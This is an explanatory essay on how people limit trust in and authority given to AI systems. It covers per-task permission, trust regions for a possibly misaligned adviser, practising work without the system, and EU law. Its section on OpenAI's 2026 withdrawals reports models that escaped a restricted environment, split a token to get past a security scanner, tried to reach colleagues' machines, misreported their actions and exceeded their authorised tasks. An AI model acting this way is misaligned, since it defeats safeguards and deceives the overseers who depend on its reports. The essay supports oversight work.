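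The threshold of 0.9 in the running example would vary by task, because it depends on how much harm a failure does relative to the benefit of a success. If the harm were 99 times the benefit, the threshold would be 0.99. An overseer who believes the chance of success is 0.95 when it is 0.8 will therefore make the wrong decision only about tasks where the harm is between 4 and 19 times the benefit. Approving tasks separately keeps her mistake from spreading to other tasks and prevents a system from gaining permission for dangerous tasks through a good record on harmless ones.

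Making a task easier to undo can justify keeping a system in a role it should otherwise lose. If an email agent holds each message for an hour so that someone can cancel it, the harm from a failure might fall from 9 to 2. The system would then need about a 0.67 chance of being sound to keep the role, so one with a 0.8 chance would qualify.

Task limits weaken the link between believing a system is good and giving it general authority. They take time, because staff must sort tasks by risk and handle permission requests. If there are too many requests, people may approve them without reading them, and the system will have more authority in practice than its formal permissions grant.

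### Limiting the influence of extreme reports

A doctor can also limit how far an AI system's report may change her mind. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out the best limit for someone whose adviser may be misaligned. In the model, the adviser reports its belief truthfully with a known probability. Otherwise it may report anything, so she prepares for the worst.

When an adviser may be misaligned, the best policy for the person it advises is provably to set a "trust region", a range of reports that she accepts at face value. She treats any report outside it as if it were at the nearest edge. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the adviser is no more than 50% likely to be aligned, she should ignore the adviser completely. As that probability rises above 50%, the region widens, provided that every piece of information is useful to her.

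In their medical example, half of patients are ill, and the doctor and the AI each have independent information. A correct decision about whether to order further tests is worth the same for ill and healthy patients. If *a* is the chance that the AI is aligned, and *a* is above one half, then

lower edge of the region = [√((1 − *a*)(1 + 2*a*)) − (1 − *a*)] / (2*a*),

and the upper edge is 1 minus this figure. When *a* is 0.8, the region runs from about 33% to 67%. Suppose the doctor's own information suggests a 30% chance of illness and the AI reports 99%. If she took the report at face value, she would conclude that the patient was 98% likely to be ill. She instead treats it as 67%, which gives a combined chance of about 47%, so she orders no further tests.

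The region depends on how likely she thinks the AI is to be aligned, so over-trust makes it too wide. A region that is too wide can still protect her. The following figures come from the example's assumptions and give the share of correct decisions:

| How she treats the AI's reports | AI aligned | AI misaligned, worst case | Average if the true chance of alignment is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 75% | 75% | 75.0% |
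| Limits them to 33–67%, the best range if she believes 0.8 | 81% | 63% | 77.5% |
| Limits them to 17–83%, the best range if she believes 0.95 | 83% | 48% | 76.0% |
| Takes them at face value | 83% | 25% | 71.7% |

A doctor who wrongly believes 0.95 still does slightly better with her limits than she would without the AI. If she took every report at face value, she would do worse than without it. The trust region therefore reduces the authority a doctor gives the AI because of a mistaken belief, without correcting the belief. But she loses some information when an aligned AI has good reason to be nearly certain.

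This method does not suit every decision. If someone has only two options and no information of her own, the best policy is generally to trust every report or none. The example also assumes that she knows how accurate an aligned AI would be, and she may overestimate that too. Dworczak and Smolin recommend writing the rule down in advance. They suggest that organisations could send extreme recommendations for more tests or a second reading, to avoid discarding an urgent warning that is correct.

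### Keeping the ability to work without the system

None of these limits will help a hospital whose staff can no longer do the work themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can hand over tasks without permanently losing control if they keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A hospital can preserve these by having staff regularly do the work unaided, keeping records in a format that other software can read, and rehearsing a day without the system.

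Suppose the hospital works without the system one day in twenty. If the system is sound, the hospital loses about 5% of its benefit, or 0.05 in the running example. If these unaided days keep the switching cost at 0.5 instead of letting it rise to 3, the hospital is better off removing a system that turns out to be worth −1.0. Unaided work thus prevents a false belief from creating a switching cost that remains after the belief is corrected.

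Rehearsals without the system also let the hospital compare results with and without it, if the hospital chooses the days at random and records the outcomes, although it may need many such days to detect a small difference. The rehearsals have to include a normal workload, because if staff save the difficult patients for the next day, they will not find out whether they could manage without the system for a month.

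### Developers that withdrew their own models

Several withdrawals at OpenAI in 2026 show how this can work when a developer is also the main user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had let staff use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. In one case, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already used the method in their own work.

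In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. This is a weakness of task-by-task permission, since a system may combine permitted actions to do something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

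This resembles authority that someone must renew based on new evidence. But the replays used situations in which the model had already misbehaved, and such failures had shaped the new safeguards, so the replays are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. The account also gives no catch rates. One of the misses OpenAI classed as minor was an attempt to connect to other employees' machines without good reason.

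OpenAI paused more of its work in August. Its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company assessed workloads individually before letting them resume and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active whether or not anyone needs them. OpenAI was denying permission by default and granting it by task, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

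In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. An overseer could not rely on such a model's own reports when deciding whether to renew its authority, and would need separate records of its actions.

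These models were not entrenched, because OpenAI changed their roles when its beliefs about them changed. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI revenue, but no customers had built their work around it or grown attached to it, as some did to GPT-4o. This makes a model much easier to withdraw before release. The failures were also conspicuous, as they were with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and subtler ones might not have prompted a pause.

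### Outside evaluators and European law

OpenAI decided for itself when its models were safe enough to use again, although it had a stake in the decision. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

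An evaluator inside the company could see failures that the company had not published, and so could correct mistaken beliefs sooner than an outsider who relied on the company's reports. The arrangement makes confidentiality and security harder to maintain, and evaluators who work alongside staff every day may come to share their assumptions. An accurate report changes nothing unless someone has to act on it, so the evaluators' influence will depend on whether they can delay a release or publish their objections. If the arrangement rests on a voluntary pledge, the company can also abandon it.

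Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including many medical devices.

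The right to override or stop a system lets people withdraw its authority without changing anyone's beliefs. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had confirmed that they understood hidden scores, but they still missed more treatments than they did without AI. According to AlphaGalileo, Buçinca says that rules such as the AI Act assume that adding a human decision-maker will reduce errors. Buçinca and another researcher found that poorly designed interaction between people and AI could undermine this oversight. A right to stop the system is also of little use to a hospital that no longer has the staff to do the work without it.

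### Withdrawing too much

Measures against over-trust can also make people reject good systems. Tomašev and colleagues note that people can quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of making at least one error in its first five answers. If a user then does the work herself and is right 55% of the time, as Erlei and colleagues expected of their participants, she will make on average 3.5 more mistakes in every ten decisions than the system would.

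Even people who know which AI system is good may not rely on it fully. Erlei and colleagues gave 30 of their 330 participants labels that identified with certainty the one good system among nine bad ones. These participants got about three more answers right in every ten than people without labels, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. The researchers suggest that they may have been overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

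The more correct answers an overseer has already checked, the less a single error should matter. In the 20-case example, an overseer who starts with a belief of 0.95 and sees an error on the first check should drop the system. If she had first checked 50 correct answers, the same error would leave her belief above 0.99, and she should keep the system. A rule that removed every system after its first error would eliminate about 95% of sound systems within 300 checked cases.

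A very harmful error can justify suspending a system before anyone knows how common such errors are. However, a system that is switched off produces no evidence that it should be reinstated. A hospital can avoid this problem by taking away the system's authority while still running it on the same patients, without showing its answers to the doctors. The hospital would pay for the work twice during the suspension, but it could compare the system's answers with what happened to the patients.
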